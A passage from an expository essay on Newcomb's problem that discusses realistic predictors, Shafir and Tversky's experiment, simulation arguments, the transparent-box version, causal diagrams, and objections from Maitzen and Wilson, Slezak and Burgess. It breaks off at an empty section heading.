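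Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on a chapter of Arif Ahmed's book about EDT, describes a simpler construction. An organiser could run the game on two successive days and fill the second day's boxes according to the player's choice on the first. Schwarz adds that the player need only be reasonably confident that the organiser has done what he claims, and thinks that many people would give this a probability above 0.8. The player would have to forget his first choice, or he would know what was in the opaque box. On the first day, he would also have to be unaware of the second game, or he could take one box to get the next day's filled.

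### A predictor who sorts people into groups

Neal responds to Bermúdez's challenge by describing a predictor that needs no unusual powers. It sorts people into categories, finds how often members of each category take one box, and bases its forecasts on those rates. Neal expects this to work because groups of people differ in nearly everything. Philosophy students probably differ from other people in how often they go to the cinema and how well they play backgammon, and it would be a coincidence if they took one box exactly as often as everyone else.

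In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to the first category and 20% to the second. Only 5% of the first category take one box, compared with 55% of the second. Among 1,000 players, that gives:

| | First category | Second category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Take both boxes | 760 | 90 | 850 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The obvious rule is to forecast whatever most members of a category do, so the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone in the first category and one-boxing for everyone in the second. It correctly forecasts the choices of 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4%).

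Neal wants the same accuracy for both, so he lets the predictor randomise. It still forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the second category, but now also does so for a share p of the first, picked by chance. This catches some of the 40 one-boxers there at the cost of mistakes about two-boxers. The two accuracies are equal when

(110 + 40p) / 150 = 760(1 − p) / 850

which gives p ≈ 0.139. The predictor is then right about 77.0% of each group, the highest equal accuracy that these categories allow.

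One-boxing is now worth about $770,000 by EDT's calculation and two-boxing about $231,000, so EDT recommends one box while CDT recommends both. They would conflict without randomising too, because EDT's recommendation depends on the sum of the two accuracies, which was 1.63 under the majority rule and is 1.54 with randomising. Equal accuracy mainly makes the case easier to state, because one figure then covers every player.

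In this example, the forecast depends on the player's category and a random draw, while the choice depends on what he thinks as he deliberates. The two match more often than they would by chance because the predictor forecasts one-boxing more often in the category where it is more common. The attribute that defines a category doesn't have to influence anyone's reasoning. Neal suggests using height, among other attributes. Being under 180 cm probably has little effect on how someone thinks about the boxes, but people under that height are more likely to be women, who may choose differently from men.

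Looking at each category separately also shows why the averages don't persuade a causal decision theorist. In the second category every opaque box is full, so one-boxers get $1,000,000 each and two-boxers get $1,001,000. In the first, about 13.9% of the boxes are full whichever choice the player makes, so two-boxers again average $1,000 more. One-boxers do better overall because 73% of them belong to the second category, compared with 11% of two-boxers. Neal hopes everyone will see that taking both boxes is right once the process is this concrete.

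A defender of EDT can accept all these figures and still disagree, because the player does not know his category and his choice is evidence about it. If he takes one box, the probability that he belongs to the second category rises from 20% to 73%. The argument that two-boxing pays more in either category relies on dominance, and the two sides already disagree about whether dominance applies here. Neal's example shows that such cases can exist and makes the causal argument more vivid, but it gives EDT's defenders no new reason to accept that argument.

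### Collecting the data

The predictor has to learn the one-boxing rates before it can use them. Neal does not trust surveys, since people often act differently when real money is at stake. His predictor therefore deceives a first batch of players. It tells them that its accuracy is, say, 70%, perhaps bribes people to pose as satisfied former players, and records the batch's choices. It then checks whether the recorded rates would allow an accuracy of 70%. If they would not, it tries a lower figure on new people, and continues until it can achieve the accuracy it announces.

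This search could fail. Players told that the predictions are 70% accurate might behave in a way that allows only 65% accuracy, players told 65% might allow only 60%, and so on down to 50%. Neal considers this unlikely. Players told a lower figure may take both boxes more often, but he sees little reason to expect them to become harder to predict.

Finer categories would improve the forecasts but need more data. Four yes-or-no attributes produce 16 categories, while 20 produce more than a million. The predictor would have to watch hundreds of millions of players to estimate the rate in each of those million categories by counting. A standard statistical model that assumes the attributes interact only in pairs needs 231 parameters. The predictor could use it to sort people into a few bands, from very unlikely to very likely one-boxers, and then count the choices in each band using a fresh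 sample, so that the counts would be valid even if the model were wrong.

Neal's hardest condition to meet is that each player must think the stated accuracy applies to him. Someone who thinks of a clever and unusual argument for two-boxing may doubt that a predictor who knew only his category could have foreseen it. Neal suggests keeping the categories secret, or making them narrow enough that an apparently unusual trait is common within them. A related difficulty is that a player who knows his own category may be able to work out the forecast from it.

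Neal therefore provides most of what Bermúdez asked for. He describes a complete process and explains why a player might believe in it. The rates in the examples are invented, and Neal says that whether anyone could stage such a game is an empirical question. His case for two-boxing requires only that readers can imagine the game in detail. The example does not refute Mackie, who had a highly accurate predictor in mind. An accuracy of 77% is enough for the theories to recommend different choices, but it is far from the near certainty of the original story.

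### Shafir and Tversky's experiment

In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported an experiment that resembles Neal's game. Forty participants first answered several dozen questions, including Prisoner's Dilemmas, to earn points that the experimenters would exchange for money. The participants then read that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their final choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 or nothing.

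According to the instructions, 92% of those who had chosen only Box B found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who had chosen both boxes. On these figures, the expected score under EDT is 0.92 × 250 = 230 points for one-boxing and 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 points for two-boxing. Of the participants, 65% took one box and 35% took both.

The program did not exist. Neal, who discusses the experiment in detail, thinks this may not matter much, because the participants seem to have believed the claim and their belief might be enough even without good evidence. He also treats the difference between the claimed accuracies, 92% for one-boxers and 83% for two-boxers, as minor.

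Other departures from his conditions are more serious. The final question was worth about a dollar, so participants may have cared about something other than money, such as finishing quickly or seeing whether the program worked. They had little reason to question the claim, and they probably spent little time deliberating, since the session lasted about 40 minutes. The report also doesn't show whether they thought the program's accuracy applied to them in particular. The result is evidence of how people respond to a quick question with small stakes, but much weaker evidence of what they would do after careful thought when $1,000,000 might be in the box.

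Shafir and Tversky also found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule and measured its accuracy using the same 40 people, rather than testing it on new participants. He still finds it plausible that a program that really made such predictions could do noticeably better than chance.

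### Why near-perfect prediction might need a simulation

A predictor that sorts people into categories can be only as accurate as the categories allow. In Neal's first example, the second category divides 55 to 45, and no forecast based on membership can separate its one-boxers from its two-boxers. Neal argues that almost perfect accuracy is possible only if the predictor simulates the player's thoughts. This is plausible because Neal's conditions leave the player free to change his mind while deliberating, so a predictor that is hardly ever wrong would seem to need to follow the player's reasoning to the end. Neal adds that such a simulation is beyond present technology and perhaps beyond any possible technology.

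He then applies functionalism, the view that a mind consists in the right pattern of processing, whatever carries it out. On this view, an accurate simulation of the player has the same conscious experiences as the player. Someone deliberating in front of the boxes therefore cannot tell whether he is the real player or the simulated one. If he is simulated, his choice causes the predictor to fill the real player's box or leave it empty.

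This changes CDT's calculation. Let s be the decider's probability that he is the simulation, and suppose he cares how much the real player receives. If he is the simulation, one-boxing adds $1,000,000 to the real player's winnings. If he is the real player, one-boxing costs him $1,000. CDT recommends one box when

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

which holds whenever s is above about 0.001. If he thinks he is equally likely to be either, one-boxing is better by $499,500. EDT recommends one box as well. Neal can therefore recommend two boxes in the feasible cases and one box here without changing his theory, because the choice influences the contents in one kind of case and not in the other.

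Both steps of the argument need support. High accuracy does not require a simulation, as a variation on another of Neal's examples shows. In the original, a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40% take one box, and everyone else takes both. A predictor that only sorts people by category can then be 94.1% accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers. If the category shrinks to a hundredth of the population, the figure rises to 99.4%. Among 1,000 people, there are then four one-boxers, all in an identifiable group of ten. The predictor reaches 99.4% by forecasting one-boxing for nearly everyone in that group and two-boxing for everyone else.

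Real people are probably not like this. Nozick found that the people he asked divided almost evenly, and it is hard to think of an attribute that would cleanly separate the two groups. Neal's claim is therefore plausible for an ordinary population, but it depends on how people deliberate and would fail for a population that was easier to sort.

A predictor might also work out where a line of reasoning leads without going through every thought on the way. A chess player can see that an opponent will recapture a queen without reproducing the opponent's experience of deciding to. If such a shortcut worked in Newcomb's problem, functionalism would not clearly imply that the predictor's calculation was conscious. A player who knew that the predictor used this shortcut could be confident that he was the real player rather than a simulation, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes.

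The argument from simulation to one-boxing depends on what the simulated player wants. One of Neal's conditions is that players care only about the money they obtain, and a simulation presumably obtains none. If a player cares only about money he receives himself, the possibility that he is a simulation gives him no reason to take one box. It does give him a reason if he regards the real player's winnings as his own, or at least wants the real player to do well. The theorist would have to specify that motive in the description of the thought experiment.

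Neal acknowledges that some readers will think the simulation breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem. They have a good argument, because the usual problem says that deliberation cannot affect the boxes, and in the simulation version some of it does. This version also fails Bermúdez's test, since EDT and CDT recommend the same act, and it would belong near the trapdoor in Mackie's table.

Neal's account might still explain why one-boxing seems so attractive when the predictor is almost infallible. But most people drawn to one-boxing have probably never wondered whether they are a simulation, so they would be right for a reason they had not considered.

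The details of the simulation can also affect which strategy is best. If each simulation is somewhat unreliable, the predictor may run several to improve its forecast, and Neal shows that the player may then do best by randomising. Suppose the predictor runs 101 simulations and follows the majority, and the player uses a random device that selects one box with probability 0.8. If the device's results are independent across simulations, most of the simulated players will almost certainly take one box. The real player then gets the million and sometimes the extra $1,000, whereas always taking one box would earn only the million.

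### Whether a case has to be realisable

Many philosophers use Newcomb's problem without believing that it could happen. Ahmed calls even the version with a 90% accurate predictor science-fictional and says that no real person will ever face it. Richard Jeffrey at first accepted Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem, but he later changed his mind and in 2004 compared Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, on which an unbroken climb leads back to the starting point. The comparison suggests that the story as a whole doesn't make sense, even though each part of it does.

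Other critics distrust their reactions to the case. Lewis describes people who refuse to have, or to rely on, intuitions about "goofball cases" so unlike real-life decisions. Their distrust is partly reasonable, because habits of judgement formed on everyday choices may mislead them when a choice is a sign of success but does nothing to cause it.

In Shafir and Tversky's Prisoner's Dilemmas, some people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice but would have defected if they had known it, whichever it was. They suggested that uncertainty might have a similar effect in Newcomb's problem. If so, some people take one box because they haven't thought through what each possible state of the box would mean for them. Neal cites this as a reason to describe the mechanism in concrete terms.

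Still, a critic who rejects a case as bizarre needs a principled account of which cases are too strange and why. Without one, a defender of any theory could dismiss whichever cases count against it. Twin prisoners, Calvinists and people with imaginary lesions are all unusual to some degree, and it is hard to see how to draw a line except by excluding the cases that are difficult for a favoured theory. Lewis had a different answer. He thought that Prisoner's Dilemmas were Newcomb problems and were all too common, so refusing to think about predictors would not remove the difficulty.

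Removing the predictor doesn't guarantee an easy problem either, because an ordinary setting can produce similar difficulties. In a puzzle that Haim Gaifman published in 1983, Adam plays checkers for $100, and his opponent promises him a further $1,000 if he behaves irrationally. Losing on purpose would normally be irrational, but here it seems to earn the larger sum, which makes it rational and so disqualifies him from the bonus. Playing to win then looks irrational, and so seems to earn the bonus. The puzzle depends on a reward for irrationality rather than on a correlation, so it cannot replace Newcomb's problem as a test of EDT and CDT.

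Schwarz thinks it matters little whether Newcomb problems could easily arise, as long as we clearly understand what one would involve. This seems the right standard. Neal meets it because he explains what his predictor does at each stage and why players would believe in its accuracy, even though staging the game would take a fortune and a lot of lying. A theorist who writes only that a being "somehow" knows what people will do does not meet it. Readers may fill the gap with a trapdoor, a hypnotist or a simulation, and what they judge rational will depend on which they picture.

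A critic can also object to the problem's structure rather than its strangeness. Maitzen and Wilson argue that the circumstances said to define Newcomb's problem generate a regress, which makes every genuine version ill-formed, however reliable the predictor is. They give a principled reason for refusing to choose any number of boxes. If they are right, a more ordinary predictor would not repair the case, because the fault is in the stipulations.

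## Checking whether the stipulations contradict one another

A story about a mind-reading alien may be perfectly consistent, while a story about an ordinary game of checkers may not be. In Gaifman's puzzle, Adam plays for $100, with a $1,000 bonus for behaving irrationally. Suppose that he can win whenever he tries, and that behaving irrationally means choosing the option that pays less. The theorist can check the story by trying every way of awarding the bonus:

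| Options that earn the bonus | Losing pays | Winning pays | Option that pays less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $100 | Losing |
| Losing only | $1,000 | $100 | Winning |
| Winning only | $0 | $1,100 | Losing |
| Both | $1,000 | $1,100 | Losing |

The bonus should go only to the option that pays less, so the first and last columns should match. They differ in every row, so no game fits the description, even though it contains nothing unusual.

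A critic who calls a case contradictory has to derive a contradiction from the stipulations or rule out every way of filling in the story. A defender needs only one complete example in which all the stipulations hold. The earlier table, with 1,000 players and a predictor who predicts 90% of each group correctly, shows that the numbers in Newcomb's problem are consistent.

A single example is not enough for a decision problem, however, because the stipulations must be consistent whichever option the decider takes. In the usual Newcomb's problem they are, even with a perfect predictor. If the decider takes only the opaque box, the predictor predicted this and the million is there; if he takes both boxes, the predictor predicted that and the opaque box is empty. The stipulations are no longer consistent for every option if he can see into the opaque box before choosing.

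### When both boxes are transparent

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the decider sees whether the million is there before he chooses. Suppose that the predictor never makes a mistake and keeps to the usual rule, which is to fill the box if and only if it predicts one-boxing. The decider can now plan to do one thing if the box is full and another if it is empty. A rule that says what to do for each thing he might observe is a policy, and he has four to choose from:

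| Policy | Predictor forecasts one box and fills it | Predictor forecasts both and leaves it empty | Consistent histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | He takes one: correct | He takes one: wrong | One |
| Always take both | He takes both: wrong | He takes both: correct | One |
| Take one if it is full, both if it is empty | He takes one: correct | He takes both: correct | Two |
| Take both if it is full, one if it is empty | He takes both: wrong | He takes one: wrong | None |

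As MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the policy in the last row, which we can call the contrary policy, falsifies every forecast. It is odd, since it means leaving $1,000 behind when the other box is empty, but a stubborn person or a very simple machine could follow it. Even a predictor that knew exactly what the contrary decider would do in each situation would have no correct forecast to make.

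Taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty has the opposite effect, because it confirms whichever forecast the predictor makes. The description therefore does not determine whether the decider leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000. The predictor would have a perfect record with him even by tossing a coin, in which case he would win $500,500 on average, or by always forecasting two-boxing, in which case he would win $1,000 every time.

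If f(x) is what the decider does when the forecast is x, then the forecast is correct when f(x) = x. The last column of the table counts the forecasts that satisfy this equation, which are called fixed points of f. There is exactly one if f gives the same act for both forecasts, two if f copies the forecast, and none if f reverses it. In the usual problem the decider cannot see the forecast, so unless he randomises, he does the same thing whatever it is, and exactly one forecast is correct. This gives a further reason for Neal's condition that players must not know the actual prediction. A player who can work out the forecast can respond to it just as if he had seen into the box.

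Lowering the accuracy to 99% does not remove the contradiction, because the predictor is still wrong about the contrary decider every time. The 99% can be true of all players taken together, if ten in every 1,000 are contrary and the predictor is right about the other 990. But a decider who is considering the contrary policy then knows that the figure would not be true of him if he adopted it.

A perfect predictor causes a further difficulty when the theorist asks what to do on seeing a full box. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, since the decider already knows what is in them. But anyone who would follow that advice never sees a full box, so the question never arises for them. To ask followers of EDT and CDT this question, the theorist should let the predictor make occasional mistakes.

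### Two ways to repair the case

MacDermott and colleagues report that Meacham avoids the contradiction by banning policies that falsify the prediction. The ban still leaves two possible histories for the self-confirming policy, and the theorist must also explain in what sense a decider under the ban is free to choose. The theorist could instead specify what the predictor does when no forecast would be right, as Nozick did for players who randomise, but would then need another rule for when either forecast would be right.

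MacDermott and colleagues adopt a neater repair from earlier writers. The predictor forecasts what the decider would do on seeing a full box, and fills the box if and only if he would then take just that one. Each policy now leads to a single result if the predictor is perfect, and to a definite average if it is right 99% of the time:

| Policy | Forecast for a full box | Result with a perfect predictor | Average at 99% |
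|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | One | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Always take both | Both | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take one if it is full, both if it is empty | One | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both if it is full, one if it is empty | Both | $0 | $10,010 |

The contrary decider no longer makes the predictor wrong, because the forecast is only about what he would do if he found the million there. A perfect predictor foresees that he would take both boxes, so it leaves out the million. He then takes only the empty box, which is consistent with the forecast. At 99% accuracy, he finds a full box one time in a hundred and leaves with $1,001,000. The rest of the time he gets nothing, so he averages $10,010.

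The repair changes what "accurate" means. When the box is empty, nobody finds out what the decider would have done if it had been full. A predictor who left the box empty for everyone would never be shown to be wrong, so a record without known errors is weaker evidence of accuracy here than in the usual problem. The theorist has to stipulate that the untested forecasts are accurate too, or describe a mechanism that would make them so.

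The theorist could also have the predictor forecast what the decider would do on seeing an empty box. Every policy would again have exactly one history, but the rewards would change. The contrary decider would take one box on seeing an empty one, so the predictor would fill it. The decider would then see a full box, take both and leave with $1,001,000. This is the highest reward of any policy, whereas under the other repair he gets the lowest. If the theorist writes only that the predictor forecasts "the choice", the reader can't tell which of these games the decider is playing.

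### Finding the fault with a causal diagram

A causal diagram can show a problem with the stipulations before anyone lists the policies. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In the standard kind of diagram, no path of arrows may lead back to where it began, so a reader can work out every variable from its causes, starting with the variables that have none.

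In the usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision and the prediction to the payoff. Neither the decision nor the prediction influences the other, so something else has to explain why they match. A theorist could add a node for the decider's predisposition. Mechanised causal graphs, which MacDermott and colleagues use, do this systematically. They give every ordinary variable a second node for its mechanism, which sets how the variable responds to its direct causes. The decision's mechanism is the decision rule, which is the same as the decider's policy when there is only one decision. The decision rule influences the decision and also the mechanism of the prediction, because the predictor forecasts differently for different kinds of decider.

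When the boxes are transparent, the decider sees the result of the prediction, so the diagram needs an arrow from the prediction to the decision. If the predictor forecasts the decision itself, the diagram also needs an arrow from the decision to the prediction, and the two arrows form a loop. If the forecast depends on the decision rule instead, the arrows run

decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → decision

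with one more arrow from the decision rule straight to the decision. This diagram has no loop. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend that accurate predictions should always depend on the decision rule. A forecast of what the decider would do on seeing a full box satisfies this, because it concerns one part of the rule.

Write r for the decision rule, m for the prediction mechanism, y for the prediction and d for the decision. The probability of a complete history is then

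P(r) × P(m | r) × P(y | m) × P(d | y, r)

The theorist can choose each of these factors independently, and the probabilities of all the histories will add up to 1. The faulty description instead specifies both how predictions depend on decisions and how decisions depend on predictions, and the two can conflict. If the predictor is 99% accurate, 99% of one-boxers found a full box, but if everyone follows the contrary policy, all of them found an empty one. MacDermott and colleagues note that this conflict would remain even if the theorist said nothing about causes.

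A loop suggests a contradiction but doesn't prove one, since three of the four policies have at least one consistent history despite it. Stipulations can also contradict one another when the diagram has no loop. Suppose the theorist adopts the repair and then adds that the forecast matches the number of boxes actually taken 99% of the time. The arrows stay the same, but the contrary decider is incompatible with the new stipulation.

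In June 2026, Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposed writing such diagrams as equations. For the usual Newcomb's problem, the main ones are:

Y := f(G, D, e₁)

A := g(D, M, G, e₂)

U := x × A + z × (1 − Y)

Y is 1 if the predictor forecasts two-boxing and 0 otherwise, A is 1 if the decider takes both boxes and 0 otherwise, and U is the payoff. The small prize is x and the large one is z. D is the decision theory the decider follows, M is his own model of the situation, and G covers the other facts the predictor uses, such as age and education. The terms e₁ and e₂ are influences that the equations leave out. Each equation computes its left-hand side from its right, so once the outside influences are fixed, the equations produce exactly one history. The equation for A leaves out Y because the decider doesn't know the forecast. Adding Y to that equation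 would model transparent boxes, and the equations would still produce one history because A does not appear in the equation for Y.

If the decider's model and the facts have separate nodes, we can check whether his beliefs are true as well as whether the facts are consistent. Sjölander uses this separation to address an apparent circle in EDT. Under EDT, a decider chooses by looking at how well people do given the act they choose, which seems to assume that they have already chosen. Sjölander replies that the decider's model exists before the act and helps to cause it, and that the facts may later turn out to match the model. Putting the steps in this order removes the circle.

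The arrow from D to Y also shows that two consistent versions of Newcomb's problem can have equally accurate predictors but differ in which theory's followers do better. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast if people followed CDT instead of EDT. If EDT's followers take one box and CDT's followers take both, CDT's followers do better on average when Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual prizes. A predictor that relies only on age and education makes the same forecast whichever theory people adopt, so Δ is 0 and CDT's followers do better, even though the predictor might be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box.

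### Maitzen and Wilson's regress

Those diagrams and tables take for granted that readers understand what the predictor predicts. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, deny this even for the usual version with an opaque box. Their argument has six premises:

1. A player faces Newcomb's problem only if he believes that the contents of the opaque box depend on a prediction of how many boxes he will take. Without this belief he has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, and taking both boxes is trivially right.
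2. The words "how many boxes he will take" are incomplete until someone says in which circumstances he will take them.
3. Those circumstances must be the ones in Newcomb's problem, so they include the player's belief about the prediction.
4. Describing that belief requires the words "how many boxes he will take" again. They are just as incomplete as before, and the description never ends.
5. The only way to stop is to let the words simply mean "two boxes". The player would then believe that the predictor had forecast two boxes and left the opaque box empty. Taking both would again be trivially right, which it is not in Newcomb's problem.
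6. Nobody can understand an infinitely long description.

They conclude that nobody understands Newcomb's problem, so nobody can solve it. They explain why people think they understand it by comparing it with the sentence "This sentence is false". Every word in that sentence is familiar, but on one standard view the sentence as a whole expresses nothing.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, that nobody can complete the phrase without describing the belief again. A theorist can instead say that the predictor has forecast what the player will do in this room at noon tomorrow. The time and place identify the choice, so the description can stop there. Maitzen and Wilson reject "those circumstances!" as an answer because it doesn't specify which circumstances are meant, but a time and a place would specify them. Similarly, a voter can understand that a pollster has forecast how he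 will vote on Thursday, even though he will know about the forecast when he votes.

The endless chain remains, since the player will choose while believing in a forecast of what he will do while believing in a forecast, and so on. But all of this follows from a short description, which we can understand without spelling out the chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* explains that a regress can be objectionable in itself or because it reveals some other fault. The fault Maitzen and Wilson allege is incomprehensibility, and the regress is evidence of it only if understanding the first step requires completing all the later ones.

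Maitzen and Wilson come close to accepting this point in a note on common knowledge. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, theorists often assume that both players know the rules, that both know that both know them, and so on. Maitzen and Wilson doubt that this regress makes every version of the dilemma incomprehensible, but they think another regress ruins the one-shot version. On their account, a rational player cooperates only if she believes that her opponent will cooperate, and his cooperation depends on what he believes about her. The online essay *Timeless Decision Theory* suggests using symmetry to end such a regress. If each player expects the other to reason in the same way and reach the same conclusion, neither has to work through the beliefs level by level. The players can then describe their situation in a sentence, whether or not cooperating is rational.

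Maitzen and Wilson also consider a version that drops the prediction and stipulates only the conditional probabilities, such as a high probability of a full box given that the player takes one. They argue that the regress returns because the conditional probability P(full | one box) = P(full and one box) / P(one box) is undefined when P(one box) is 0. They hold that a rational player gives one-boxing zero probability unless he accepts the stipulated conditional probabilities, but he can accept them only if he already gives one-boxing a probability above zero.

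This shows only that the player must either accept the figures and give one-boxing some positive probability, or do neither. The policy of taking one box if and only if it is full has the same form, with two consistent histories and no contradiction. The theorist can choose the first option by stipulating that the player accepts the figures and has not made up his mind. If the player gives one-boxing a probability of even 5%, all the ratios are defined.

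### Slezak's paradox and Burgess's defence

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, agrees that Newcomb's problem is defective but thinks Maitzen and Wilson have misdescribed the defect. In his view, "This sentence is false" causes trouble because people understand it, and Newcomb's problem is likewise both intelligible and paradoxical. He argues that the predictor reflects the player's own decision back to him, so the player is really playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against himself.

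Slezak derives the paradox from two statements: the player chooses the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, and the predictor forecasts whatever the player chooses. Together they imply "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose", which nobody can do. He concludes that there is no right number of boxes to take and that the dispute between EDT and CDT is misconceived. He considers the problem an illusion that arises when people try to include a prediction of their own behaviour in their deliberation.

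The statement that the player chooses the opposite of the forecast again describes the contrary policy. When both boxes are transparent, a player can follow this policy, and Slezak's derivation correctly shows that a perfect predictor cannot exist alongside him. When one box is opaque, the player doesn't know the forecast, so he cannot base his choice on it. He may take both boxes hoping that the predictor forecast one-boxing, but his hope doesn't make the forecast wrong. The argument for two-boxing doesn't require a wrong forecast either, since it applies whatever the forecast was.

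The other statement requires a predictor that is always right, but Slezak describes one that is right 95% of the time. About 50 of every 1,000 two-boxers would find the million with his predictor, but none would with a perfect one, so no player could receive the highest payoff, $1,001,000. This may be why the problem feels like a trap, since the payoff table lists a prize that the player won't win whichever choice he makes. Each choice still leads to a consistent history.

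Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, treats the prediction and the choice as effects of a common cause. The decider can influence what the predictor finds only until it has gathered its information. Burgess therefore thinks that a decider who gets the chance should commit to one-boxing before then, and that taking both boxes is rational afterwards.

Slezak objects that this separates the brain state the predictor examines from the one that constitutes the decision. The gap seems to let the decider change his mind and outwit the predictor, but a reliable predictor would have foreseen that. The objection would be serious if the predictor had to be infallible, because the earlier state would then have to determine the later choice completely. If the predictor is 95% accurate, the earlier state needs only to make the choice very likely, so a few people can change their minds unexpectedly.

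*Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012) defends the problem's legitimacy against Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak, and Graham Priest. Priest holds that rationality requires the decider to take one box and also to take both. He relies on the claims that the decider will be rich if he takes one box, because the predictor foresaw it, and poor if he takes both, for the same reason. Burgess answers that the decider must not imagine both cases at once, because by the time he chooses, the predictor has examined him and found the brain state of either a one-boxer or a two-boxer, and it cannot have found both.

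Burgess's answer works as a defence of consistency, because the two claims belong to different histories and contradict each other only if the histories are combined. It is less effective as an argument for two-boxing. The decider does not know what the predictor found, and a defender of EDT can consider each history separately and prefer the one in which he ends up rich.

Burgess also compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending at midnight to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next day. The money arrives before the time for drinking, so the person has a reason to form the intention but none to carry it out. People disagree about whether anyone could form the intention while knowing this. That makes the puzzle hard, but it doesn't make the offer incoherent. Burgess thinks Newcomb's problem likewise gives deciders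 a reason to intend something they have no reason to do.

### Looking for one history for every policy

The method used on the transparent boxes can test any case by checking whether each policy the decider could follow has exactly one consistent history. The theorist lists the decider's possible observations and acts. With k acts and n possible observations there are kⁿ policies, so two acts and two observations give four. For each policy, the theorist tries everything the predictor might do, follows each resulting history to its end and crosses out any that breaks a stipulation.

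If no history remains, the stipulations contradict one another for that policy, and the theorist has to change a stipulation or explain why the decider cannot adopt the policy. If more than one history remains, a stipulation is missing. When the case involves chance, the theorist looks for one history for each way the chance events could turn out, or for a single probability distribution over the histories.

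Consider the symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging, where being willing to pay $100 on one side of the coin earns $10,000 on the other. With a perfect predictor, the four policies give these results:

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
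| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Every policy has exactly one history for each side of the coin, so the stipulations don't contradict one another. The essay's author and the commenter could both accept the whole table. They disagreed only about which rows describe a policy the decider could really follow.

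## Using one notion of free choice throughout

The word "could" is also hard to interpret in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 could have taken one box, but it is unclear whether he could have had the million. The 2009 essay that set out the three requirements traces this difficulty to free will and argues that anyone who uses Newcomb's problem against CDT relies on two incompatible ideas of freedom.

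### The argument from two kinds of freedom

Unless the predictor's success is just luck, something must link its forecasts to people's choices. According to the essay, the decider need not know how this link works, but he should know that it exists.

The theorist then applies CDT. According to the essay, this means treating the choice as independent of the link, so that the decider can settle on two boxes without the link already reflecting his decision. The essay calls this "naive free will". But the theorist applies the link again when working out the payoffs, so people who settle on two boxes find the opaque box empty. The essay says the choice cannot be independent of the link in the CDT calculation and still be bound by it in the outcome.

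The essay adds that CDT need not assume naive free will. A decider who was allowed to use the link between his decision and the forecast would reason that the predictor will have forecast whatever he decides. His decision would then in effect determine whether the box was full, so CDT would recommend taking one box. If his decision were not bound to the forecast, taking both would be right. CDT would give the correct answer either way, so the case would be no objection to it. In an earlier online discussion, the critic had complained that theorists ask us to assume that the choice causes the money to be there, and then forbid us to call this causing.

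### Free choices that have causes

A choice can be free in the ordinary sense and still have causes. A waiter who has served the same customer for years might put her usual fish on the grill as she walks in. Her tastes explain both his guess and her order. She still chooses the fish, and she doesn't have to ignore her tastes to choose it freely. One commenter on the essay similarly argued that since Newcomb's problem doesn't mention free will, we should assume that people in it choose as people do everywhere else.

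Compatibilists think a choice can be free even if earlier events fully determine it, and incompatibilists disagree. A theorist can avoid this dispute by making the predictor fallible. A predictor that is right 90% of the time only needs earlier facts to make each choice likely, which both groups can accept. If the predictor has to be infallible, an incompatibilist may reasonably doubt that the people it examines are free, but this doubt is about the predictor and applies equally to EDT.

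The essay's last step is also doubtful. It moves from "the predictor will have forecast whatever I decide" to "my decision fills the box". The first claim can be true even if the second is false, because the forecast and the decision can have a common cause. Two thermometers in the same room usually agree, but warming one in your hand does not change the reading on the other.

CDT also makes more use of the link than the essay allows. Let q be the decider's probability that he will take one box. If the predictor's conditional accuracy is 90%, his probability that the million is there is

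p = 0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8 × q

A decider who leans towards two boxes, with q at 0.25, gives the million a probability of 0.3. Under CDT, one-boxing is then worth $300,000 and two-boxing $301,000. If he comes to think he will probably take one box, and q rises to 0.75, the figures become $700,000 and $701,000. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) describes how someone who moves towards two-boxing grows more pessimistic about the million, while the advantage of two-boxing never changes. Under CDT, the decider uses the link to work out how likely the million is, then holds that probability fixed while comparing the acts.

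Wavering between one box and two changes only the decider's estimate of whether the money is there. Another commenter worried that the money itself would seem to appear and disappear. Similarly, someone who wonders whether she has a gene for liking coriander can revise her estimate as she chews, without changing her genes. The commenter objected that people choose how many boxes to take but not whether they like coriander. That difference is real, and it may explain why Newcomb's problem feels so strange, since the decider can produce the evidence at will. But it does not show that he produces the money. EDT and CDT disagree about whether he should act for the sake of the evidence.

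### Where the imagined change is made

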